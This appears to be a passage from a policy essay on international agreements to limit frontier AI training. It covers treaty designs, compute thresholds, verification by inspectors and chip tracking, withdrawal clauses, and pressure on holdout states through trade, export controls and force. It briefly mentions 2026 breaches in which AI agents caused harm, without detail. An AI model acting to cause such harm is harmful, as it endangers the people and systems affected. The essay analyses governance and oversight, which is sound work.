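Governments have occasionally claimed an unlimited right to act within their own borders. In 1895 the US Attorney General, Judson Harmon, advised that international law did not prevent the United States from diverting water from the Rio Grande, on which Mexican farmers depended. The United States nevertheless agreed by treaty in 1906 to share the water, and in the Trail case it demanded that Canada take responsibility for harm caused from Canadian soil. The judges did not recognise a right to harm other countries freely in any of the cases above. A sovereigntist who opposes AI rules by arguing that a state may allow anything within its borders is therefore claiming more than sovereignty includes.

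Present law largely leaves each state to decide for itself how to meet its duty of care. No customary rule specifies how much compute a developer may use without a licence, which tests a model must pass, or when foreign inspectors may enter a laboratory. The Commission's articles call for advance authorisation, but the host government grants it, so the requirement is little help where that government leaves AI development uncontrolled.

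The Chernobyl accident showed how little a general duty may achieve without more specific rules. In 1986 an explosion at the Soviet nuclear plant spread radioactive fallout across much of Europe, and the Soviet government was slow to tell its neighbours. No state brought a claim against it, but within five months governments had adopted a convention that requires early notification of nuclear accidents. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the arbitrators could impose measurable limits only because a treaty had authorised them. The legal case for an AI treaty is similar. States would have to agree on thresholds, inspections and a power to stop dangerous work before it causes harm, because the general duty of care supplies none of them.

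## What would a binding agreement require, and could compliance be checked?

Several groups have drafted treaties with the specific limits that the general duty of care lacks. The drafts differ on how much AI development to stop and which governments should decide.

### Four designs

In June 2026, Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion for an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Miotti believes nobody knows how to control such a system, so no licence or safety test could make it acceptable to build one. Under his proposal, the United States would ban it at home and seek an international agreement to ban it everywhere. In the article, he does not specify which work would count as a step towards superintelligence or who would rule on disputed cases.

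*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes allowing AI development above a compute threshold only if developers submit to audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable.

This design depends on tests that can recognise a dangerous model, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are immature. Rewording a prompt can significantly alter a model's score, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. An institute would therefore often have to decide on ambiguous results, and its decisions would depend heavily on who bears the burden of proof. In an earlier proposal, Miotti and Akash Wasil put that burden on developers, who would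 have to provide positive evidence of safety.

A third model is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Norway's prime minister compared it to the institution he proposed in September 2026. The agency writes standards and inspects nuclear sites, but the main prohibitions are in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force more than a decade after the agency began work. An AI agency could likewise start with standards and voluntary inspections, then check compliance with binding limits once states had agreed on some. But the five nuclear-weapon states that the treaty recognises accept inspections only at sites they volunteer. If the leading AI powers had a similar exemption, an AI agency would have the least access to the most advanced laboratories.

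*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no such exemption. It combines strict limits on training with an agency that inspects every party. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes almost the same limits but gives the main decisions to the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

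| Design | What it would stop | Whom it would cover | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | All development of superintelligence | The United States first, then every state that joins | Left open |
| Conditional treaty | Large projects with unacceptable risks | Developers above a compute threshold | AI safety institutes |
| Inspection agency with strict limits | Large training runs and some research | All parties | A council of 15 states, mostly by majority |
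| US–China draft | Large training runs and some research | All parties | The United States and China, by consensus |

### The limits in the US–China draft

Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much training would produce it, so they set limits on training well below the level they consider dangerous. They want every country to join because developers elsewhere could catch up during a partial pause. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer might take a couple of years if both countries paused.

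The draft sets these thresholds for training, measured in operations:

- Developers may train models freely below 10²².
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer must first report its code, its data and the planned amount of compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10²⁴, training is illegal, with possible exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.
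- For further training of a model that existed before the agreement, the legal maximum is 10²³.

Developers already train models far above these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by then between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would be 500 times the 10²⁴ limit. According to Scholefield and colleagues, other treaty proposals set thresholds between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. In some of these proposals, developers above the threshold would face only extra oversight.

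The draft would have let companies keep running the models they already had, so it would have done little about the breaches of 2026, in which agents running on such models caused harm. It would mainly have prevented more capable successors. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models were probably too weak to speed up AI research substantially. They accept that once a model is dangerous to run, an agreement must control its use as well as its training, which would require more intrusive checks.

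The draft also regulates chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters and register the location, type and number of their chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. It would need permission to move AI chips and have to give 14 days' notice. Private owners could keep their chips, but some might have to move small clusters to a larger data centre and use them remotely.

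The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. The owner of an unregistered cluster of 16 H100s, running efficiently, could reach the lower threshold of 10²² operations without approval in about a week, but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴.

Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Most of these factories are in Taiwan, which might be unable to sign the agreement because few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following nuclear practice. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts international inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

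### Why a fixed threshold decays

A compute threshold stands in for a limit on capability, since nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. As algorithms improve, a fixed threshold would allow much more capable models. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁴ operations three years into the agreement would produce a model that would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the start (10²⁴ × 3³).

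To keep the permitted capability constant, the parties would have to divide the threshold by 27, to about 3.7 × 10²². The limit on unregistered clusters would have to fall in proportion, from 16 H100s to 0.6, so even a single H100 would need registration. If the limits kept falling, inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

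One response is to revise the threshold often. Scholefield and colleagues report that Miotti and Wasil proposed a review at least once a year, and that other researchers have suggested one every couple of months. Frequent revision keeps the limit meaningful, but monitoring would still extend to ever smaller computers.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to slow the improvement itself. Their draft restricts research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, into training methods that would work outside monitored sites, and into more efficient AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Nobody in a member state could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

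To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the technical body could monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. But they concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach to AI and would be hard to detect. The research limits are therefore the hardest part of the draft to verify, but the compute limits lose their effect without them.

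### Who would decide

In this draft, an Executive Council sets policy. It starts with the United States and China as members and can admit others. Either of these two countries can veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body's director can change a threshold at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

The consensus rule prevents one power from loosening the limits alone, but it also lets one power block a reduction in them. A fixed threshold becomes more permissive each year, so deadlock favours the side that wants more development.

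The Council's consensus rule also weakens inspections. Any party that suspects a secret site can request a challenge inspection, and if the Council agrees, the host must admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to also rely heavily on their own intelligence services.

In the version on the book's website, a simple majority of the 15-member council can order an inspection. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which have no veto, and ten to elected states. Its terms are stronger, but the leading powers would probably be less willing to accept them. It would also give smaller states more influence than the US–China draft, which lets them recommend amendments but allows only its Council to adopt them. A state that joins under that draft therefore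 accepts obligations that two other states can later change.

### How inspectors would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not been peer reviewed, divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the declared uses of chips follow the rules, and that nobody is using undeclared chips to break them. The paper covers work that takes thousands of chips for several months.

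Verification starts with governments declaring their data centres and chips, and operators recording what the chips are doing. These reports prove little by themselves, but they give inspectors specific claims to test.

Inspectors then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no chips are removed. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could begin this immediately if they granted access. Satellites can help find large undeclared sites. In *Persuasion*, Miotti cites the Federation of American Scientists, which used free satellite images to map the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

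Smaller sites are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves, which is easiest if it starts at the factory. Governments would need sales records to find chips made before tracking began, but these records are incomplete where chips have been smuggled, as in China.

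Future chips could report their own location. A server would send a chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres from the server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, so the method would fail if someone extracted that key.

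Inspectors who know where chips are still need to check what the chips compute. They could use compute accounting, which compares the work a site could have done with the work they can confirm. For example, a site with 1,000 H100s has 720,000 chip-hours available over 30 days. At 40 per cent of peak speed, each chip-hour provides about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the whole site could just reach the 10²⁴ limit in that time. If inspectors confirm how the site used 700,000 chip-hours, the other 20,000 allow only about 3 × 10²² operations, or 3 per cent of the limit. But small gaps at many sites can add up, so a margin that is harmless at one site may be too large if every site in a country is allowed it.

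Inspectors could check the operator's records by repeating a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. They could also measure electricity use or the data passing between chips. Another option is to slow the connections between groups of chips, which can hamper training but leave ordinary use intact, because chips exchange much less data when answering users' questions.

These checks could expose a developer's code and weights, its customers' data, or military work. To prevent this, a secure processor could run a test that both governments had approved and release only the result. Inspectors could also repeat work in a small data centre that both sides guard. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state, and they call mutually trusted computing facilities a "tall order".

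### What is ready

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to evade all six.

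The three verification layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, but nobody knows how well they would work. If each had an independent 50 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, the project would have a one-in-eight chance of escaping all three. But a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, so the real chance of escape could be much higher.

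Baker and colleagues give no timetable, but they expect that states will be able to circumvent the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The estimates in the table come from Scher and Thiergart and from Scher and colleagues, who draw partly on earlier work on chip security.

| Method | Present state | Expected development time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Usable now, with access to sites | None |
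| Slower connections between groups of chips | Needs minor changes to existing technology | No figure given |
| A secure monitoring device added to existing chips | Needs design and testing | Under two years for one version |
| Monitoring built into chips | Weaker versions are feasible sooner | Months for weaker versions, two to five years for strong ones |

Strong monitoring would then take further time to install. Scher and colleagues think governments could add it to existing chips in one to two years if they were already tracking those chips. These periods begin only when serious development begins, and in late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on built-in monitoring since the earlier estimate. Aaron Scher is an author of both works, which come from the same institute, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

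Some of the technology needed to verify compliance is still missing, so an agreement signed soon would depend on people with physical access. Scher and Thiergart think such access can substitute for much of that technology, and that states could therefore verify many agreements even at short notice. But foreign inspectors would have to see more to make up for what the technology can't do.

### Ending an agreement and leaving it

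Limits on AI also delay its benefits, so states will want to know when the limits end. Finke (2026), in the July workshop paper *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, distinguishes two kinds of exit. The parties may relax or end the limits because the agreement has achieved its purpose, or one state may leave before then. Finke argues that a good agreement makes the first kind of exit more likely and the second less likely. The earlier treaties he surveys, on weapons, the climate and the ozone layer, mainly regulate early departure, and none specifies how to recognise that it has achieved its purpose.

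When to relax the limits depends on why states adopted them. States that feared losing control of AI might wait until researchers could explain a model's outputs, but that progress would be irrelevant to states that feared mass unemployment. Two governments could therefore accept the same compute limit for different reasons and later disagree about when to raise it. Companies would also have a strong incentive to meet the formal condition for raising the limit without removing the danger.

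Finke compares several possible conditions. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't measure the risk. A panel of experts could follow the risk more closely, but governments may not want to be bound by its judgement. He gives most weight to whether a condition reflects the risk, followed by national sovereignty, ease of verification and precedent.

He recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This gives a state that wants to resume development a reason to reject every proposal, because the limits eventually end if the parties keep disagreeing. Scher and colleagues instead propose an agreement with no end date, which gives a state that wants the limits to continue less reason to compromise.

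The two proposals also differ on early withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outsider suddenly obtaining enough chips to rival the members. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would be free to respond by the time the outsider had built one. But a member that left for a worse reason would also give the others only four months to prepare.

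Scher and colleagues would require a state to give twelve months' notice before leaving the agreement. During that time, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would face the same measures as any other non-party, so it would not regain the freedom to build frontier AI. They want high barriers to withdrawal because North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

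The draft agreement, like many arms-control treaties, lets a state leave if the state itself decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited its missile defences.

Drafters could omit the withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party could then generally leave only if all the others consented or the parties had intended to allow withdrawal. Finke would prefer omitting the clause if no outsider could develop frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval treaty is a weak precedent because it allowed a party to end it on two years' notice, as Japan did.

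### Why Washington and Beijing would refuse

Chatham House, a London think tank, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both leading powers. The United States has no incentive to constrain its AI companies through a treaty because it can regulate them itself. China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

The US–China draft would put American inspectors in Chinese data centres and require developers to show their training code and data. China is said to reject these requirements. Better technology might weaken this objection by letting inspectors confirm a result without seeing the confidential information behind it, but these methods need the most development.

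Technology would do little to change the American position. The United States can regulate OpenAI without a treaty but cannot regulate a Chinese laboratory, so its reason for refusing a treaty holds only while it worries more about constraints on its own companies than about what others might build. Chatham House suggests that durable governance may emerge only after a crisis makes inaction too harmful. The breaches of mid-2026 were not enough to change the American position, and the United States still opposed global governance at the Security Council that September.

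## How could rules be enforced on states that stay outside?

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. If the United States and China dropped their objections and agreed to limit AI training, a third country could still allow larger runs on its territory, subject only to the general duty of care. If other countries signed and the two leading powers stayed out, the treaty would not cover most frontier development. In both cases, the parties would have to offer states benefits for joining or put them at a disadvantage for staying out. Governments have tried both in regulating nuclear weapons, refrigerants, banking and shipping, and their experience is a fair guide to what might work for AI.

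### Rewards for joining

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, they gain access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963, President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them today, and the treaty has 191 parties. The treaty is only part of the explanation, since American protection also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan a reason not to acquire nuclear weapons.

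The bargain failed with some of the countries that most wanted nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built them. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. India got some of the rewards without joining. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control most nuclear exports, exempted India from its rule against supplying countries that don't open all their nuclear sites to inspectors. The United States, which wanted India as a partner, had pressed for the exemption.

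In their US–China draft, Scher and colleagues propose a similar bargain in which members could keep running AI chips under supervision and outsiders would lose access to them. They expect nearly every other state to follow if the United States and China lead the coalition. But they also consider one superintelligence built by a non-member as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. By that standard, even one failure like the Non-Proliferation Treaty's four would be unacceptable, though a treaty against lesser dangers could still work with a few holdouts.

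The reward would also have to be something outsiders can't get elsewhere. Large clusters of chips meet that condition for now. Access to AI models is a weaker reward, because anyone can download an open-weight model without joining.

### Bans on trade with outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer by phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators, aerosols and insulating foam. It bars parties from trading CFCs with non-parties and from importing products from them that contain CFCs. The parties can exempt a non-party that proves it meets the same standards.

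A ban on trade with countries outside a treaty becomes more powerful as more countries join. Suppose a country saves $2 billion a year by staying out and exports $10 billion of the affected goods. If it can't find other buyers, it gains from staying out only while the parties buy less than a fifth of those exports. Once the largest markets have joined, most other countries lose by staying out.

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 98 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it used in 1990. The trade ban was only one cause of this success. A fund paid developing countries' extra costs, and the chemical industry had found affordable substitutes for CFCs. Because almost every state joined, the parties rarely had to use the ban, which makes its separate effect hard to measure.

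Two of these conditions are missing for AI. A customs laboratory can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but cannot easily tell whether a foreign company used a forbidden model to design a drug or write a program. Frontier models also have no substitute that gives a government or company the same advantages without the risk. Older or more specialised models may be good enough for many commercial uses, but a military that fears a rival will want the strongest.

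### Cheating by members

Joining a treaty doesn't guarantee compliance. The Montreal Protocol required all countries to end CFC production by 2010, with small exemptions. In 2018, atmospheric scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that annual emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. Countries were reporting almost no production, so someone was probably making it illegally. The following year, another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Environmental investigators had also found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

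China increased its inspections and closed illegal factories. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their earlier level. Other countries achieved this without sanctions. The offenders were private companies, and the Chinese government had little reason to protect them once their emissions were publicly known.

The Soviet Union cheated on a larger scale and for much longer. It was a founding party to the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and bans such weapons entirely but does not provide for inspections. At about the same time, the Soviet government expanded a secret programme that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The convention allowed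 other parties to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed much of the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

A secret AI project would resemble the Soviet programme more than the foam factories, because a training run releases nothing that neighbouring countries can measure. Satellites may reveal the data centre, but not what it computes. A government running the project itself would also have more reason to hide it than China had to hide the work of a few foam companies.

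### Public lists and market pressure

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 members, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The standards are not legally binding, but the group and its regional partners assess almost every country, including those that had no part in writing them. The group puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" if they agree to correct them. It puts the worst cases on a "black list" and asks its members to take measures against them.

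The grey list imposes no formal penalty, but foreign banks respond by checking transactions more closely, charging more or closing accounts, and investors put their money elsewhere. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of a country's annual output. Their data covered 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. At that rate, a country with an output of $20 billion would lose about $1.5 billion of inflows. A small haven would probably earn much less than that in taxes and fees from a few data centres, though lost investment is not the same as lost income. The loss for any one country could also differ from the average, and listed countries may have had other problems that deterred investors.

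Many governments work hard to leave the Financial Action Task Force's grey list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. The United Arab Emirates was on it from March 2022 to February 2024 and changed its laws and enforcement to get off. The country is now building some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China. But some governments may pass the required laws and enforce them weakly, so a body that rated AI regulation would have to examine inspections and penalties as well as laws.

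Listing by the Financial Action Task Force has worked badly against countries with little left to lose and against those with powerful allies. Iran and North Korea stayed on its black list for years, but sanctions had already cut them off from most of the world's banks. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine, but put it on neither the black list nor the grey list, despite Ukraine's requests.

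An AI list could discourage the lenders, insurers and cloud customers that a data centre needs. A bad rating would increase distrust, which in Lokshin's model can cancel the advantage of cheap electricity. The list would have little effect on a government that paid for its own data centre and used the models itself.

### Inspection at the point of entry

A shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which charge foreign owners for registration, together account for more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping capacity. Critics call such registries flags of convenience because some have supervised ships poorly. In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany and spilled over 200,000 tonnes of oil on the French coast.

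European governments enforce international shipping standards by inspecting foreign ships that enter their ports. Under an agreement they signed in Paris in 1982, inspectors check whether a ship meets the standards and can detain it until the owner repairs the defects. They apply the standards even to ships whose flag state has not ratified the relevant treaty. The treaties require this so that these ships get no advantage. Members of the agreement now carry out about 17,000 inspections a year.

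About 11 per cent of these inspections ended in detention in the mid-1990s, compared with 3 or 4 per cent in recent years. Safety probably improved, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because inspectors have also changed how they choose ships. Port inspections miss ships that avoid the ports concerned. Many of the old tankers that carry Russian and Iranian oil under obscure flags now sail mainly between countries that don't scrutinise them.

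Aviation regulators use a similar power, but they judge a foreign government instead of individual vehicles. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. Mexico is much larger than a typical haven, but the United States could restrict its airlines in this way because they depended on the US market.

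*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes applying this approach to AI through an International AI Organization, which would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies or individual models. The organization would check whether a country's rules meet international minimum standards and whether the government enforces them. Member states could then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and ban exports of specialised chips to those jurisdictions. A country would need to adopt these trade rules itself to be certified, so each new member would add to the pressure on those outside.

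Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major powers could start the scheme by agreeing on the first standards and using trade to draw in other states. But a weak state might fail certification because it lacks trained staff, which a trade ban would not fix. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes helping poorer countries implement the standards so that they can gain access to advanced AI.

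Import bans would control products much better than laboratories, because they would not affect a developer that sold nothing abroad. The proposal also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, which Trager and colleagues think needs separate treatment. A government could therefore be certified for its civilian rules while running a reckless military AI project.

### Withholding chips

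Export controls affect the laboratory more directly, because they deny it hardware before it trains any models. So few companies make advanced chips that a small group of exporting countries could enforce a rule that most of the world has not agreed to.

Belfield proposes enforcing rules on outside states through a Secure Chips Agreement. Manufacturers would register each advanced chip under a unique identity. Inspectors would later track chips from owner to owner and carry out random audits, and new chips would have built-in security features. In the final stage, countries could import the chips only if an international agency had certified their AI regulation. The threat of losing future supplies would be strongest while developers needed new chips to keep up.

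The draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would create a presumption against selling AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to states outside the treaty, and would allow sales of other advanced chips to those states only with the treaty agency's permission. The draft defines "advanced" broadly enough to cover many ordinary phones and computers. A state that refused to join could therefore face shortages far beyond its AI industry, which would put more pressure on its government but also do more harm to its residents.

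The main evidence so far comes from American export controls on chips for China, which began in October 2022. Chinese companies have partly evaded them by smuggling and renting chips. The controls have made Chinese AI development more expensive and probably slower, but haven't stopped it. They have also given China a strong reason to build its own chip industry, which few other countries could afford to do.

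Exporters are now coordinating their controls more closely. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They promised to work together to protect chips, software and know-how, and to stop the theft and smuggling of AI technology. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA. All ten countries belong to Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025.

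The group lacks some important members. Taiwan, the main manufacturer of AI chips, did not sign, and neither did the Netherlands, home to the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. UA.News' *US and nine countries sign AI supply chain security declaration* relayed a report that the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. The practical details are also unsettled, as the text in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) creates a shared understanding of what needs protection but leaves much of the further work to working groups.

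More importantly, the declaration concerns technology that "hostile actors" could use to gain a military, intelligence or economic advantage (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*), not the safety of AI development. A country could guard its chips perfectly and leave its own laboratories unsupervised. Earlier in the year, in June, 35 countries signed the same initiative's declaration on AI opportunity, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises that declaration as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict rules.

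To enforce safety rules, the exporters would have to make chip sales depend on whether the buyer's country follows those rules. Restrictions give a government a reason to comply only if compliance would end them. The United States restricts chip sales to Chinese companies because they are Chinese, so stricter safety rules in China wouldn't restore the supply. Tseng reports that China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by objecting to "exclusive groupings". That objection would be harder to make if the exporters sold chips to any country that met a published safety standard, but the United States would have to give up some of its strategic advantage.

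### Orders from the Security Council

The UN Security Council, whose decisions bind every UN member, has occasionally used that power to make general law. In 2004, after investigators exposed the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's secret trade in nuclear technology, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution applies to every state, whether or not it belongs to the weapons treaties. States must not help terrorists or other non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and they must pass and enforce laws against such activity and control the relevant materials.

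More than 180 states have sent the Council at least one report on their measures, even though few of them negotiated the obligation. These reports are evidence only of what governments say they have done. The committee that oversees the resolution can offer advice and arrange assistance, but it cannot inspect a country without its consent or punish one that does nothing. Many governments have been slow to adopt the required controls, often because they lack money and trained officials.

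A similar resolution could oblige every state to license large training runs and to prosecute anyone who conducts one secretly. It would be suited to dealing with havens and weak states, and could take effect at once, without years of ratification. However, it would have to cover companies and government laboratories as well as terrorists, and permanent members might resist a rule that applied to them.

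A permanent member of the Security Council could also veto such a resolution or obstruct its enforcement later. The Council imposed increasingly severe sanctions on North Korea after its first nuclear test in 2006, yet North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions. North Korea is poor and isolated, but a permanent member protects it. A haven for uncontrolled AI development might get the same protection if it served one of the great powers.

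### Force

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement allows the use of force. If there is credible evidence that any state is developing superintelligence, or is about to, a party may take "Protective Actions" to prevent it. These may include sabotage by cyberattack, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The clause applies equally to members, former members and states that never joined.

Under the draft, force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacking state must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop, and must not annex territory or try to replace the other state's government. The draft's Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, but because it needs consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself.

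The draft also makes force easier to justify by presuming that anyone who conducts unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is trying to create superintelligence. DeepSeek-V3, for example, exceeds the training limit. If a non-member trained a model that large to improve its tax service, other states could treat the work as an attempt to build a machine able to destroy humanity.

The legal basis for using force is weak. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51, which the draft cites, preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept force against a danger that may arise later. Training a model is not an attack. In 1981 the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear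 reactor, which Israel expected to produce material for weapons.

The treaty could not make such strikes lawful by declaring them so. Its members could promise not to treat strikes as aggression, but they could not waive an outsider's rights, and the UN Charter overrides conflicting treaties. The version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges that its drafters are not well versed in international law. The Security Council could lawfully authorise force if no permanent member vetoed it.

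Past attacks on nuclear programmes had mixed results. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor Israel destroyed in 2007. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which damaged many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Iran replaced them and expanded its programme. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and for months afterwards international inspectors could not verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

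A data centre is in some ways an easier target than a uranium plant. It is large and fragile, depends on outside power, and would take a small country years to replace if exporters withheld new chips. But an attack would not destroy copies of the model weights stored elsewhere or the engineers' knowledge. It might also persuade the government to hide its next project better, as Iraq did.

Attackers would also sometimes choose the wrong targets. Suppose non-members have 1,000 large data centres, of which ten are being used for forbidden training. Analysts identify nine of those ten, but also wrongly suspect 5 per cent of the others. Only nine of the roughly 59 suspected sites, or 15 per cent, would then be breaking the rules. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever violations are rare. Inspections could shorten the list, although holdouts would be the states least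 likely to admit inspectors.

Any of these strikes could start a war, particularly if the target had nuclear weapons or an ally that did. The danger of war might deter a government from a reckless project, and some strategists think states could rely on such threats without a treaty. Using force to enforce a treaty makes sense only if the project's expected harm is greater than the war's. That may be true of a project likely to kill billions of people, but it is not true of one that would cause only the kind of damage AI agents have caused so far.

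### A haven and a great power

Suppose a country of two million people invites a foreign developer to train a model on 160,000 H100s without supervision. The main exporters could refuse to supply the chips, and even a few of them could do so without a universal treaty. Banks and insurers could refuse to finance a site worth billions of dollars, and certified countries could refuse its products, leaving few other customers. The government could probably gain more by accepting supervised data centres than by defending one reckless developer. Force would seldom be necessary. The pressure would fail mainly if the country already had the chips, if the dangerous work needed very few of them, or if a great power protected the country.

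The same measures mostly fail against the United States or China because these countries control what the measures depend on. American companies design most of the world's AI chips, banks everywhere need access to dollars, and few exporters can afford to lose the American market. China makes some of its own chips and is the largest trading partner of many of the countries that would have to punish it. Both can veto Security Council resolutions and have nuclear weapons. Russia, which has a much smaller economy, continued its war in Ukraine after Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves.

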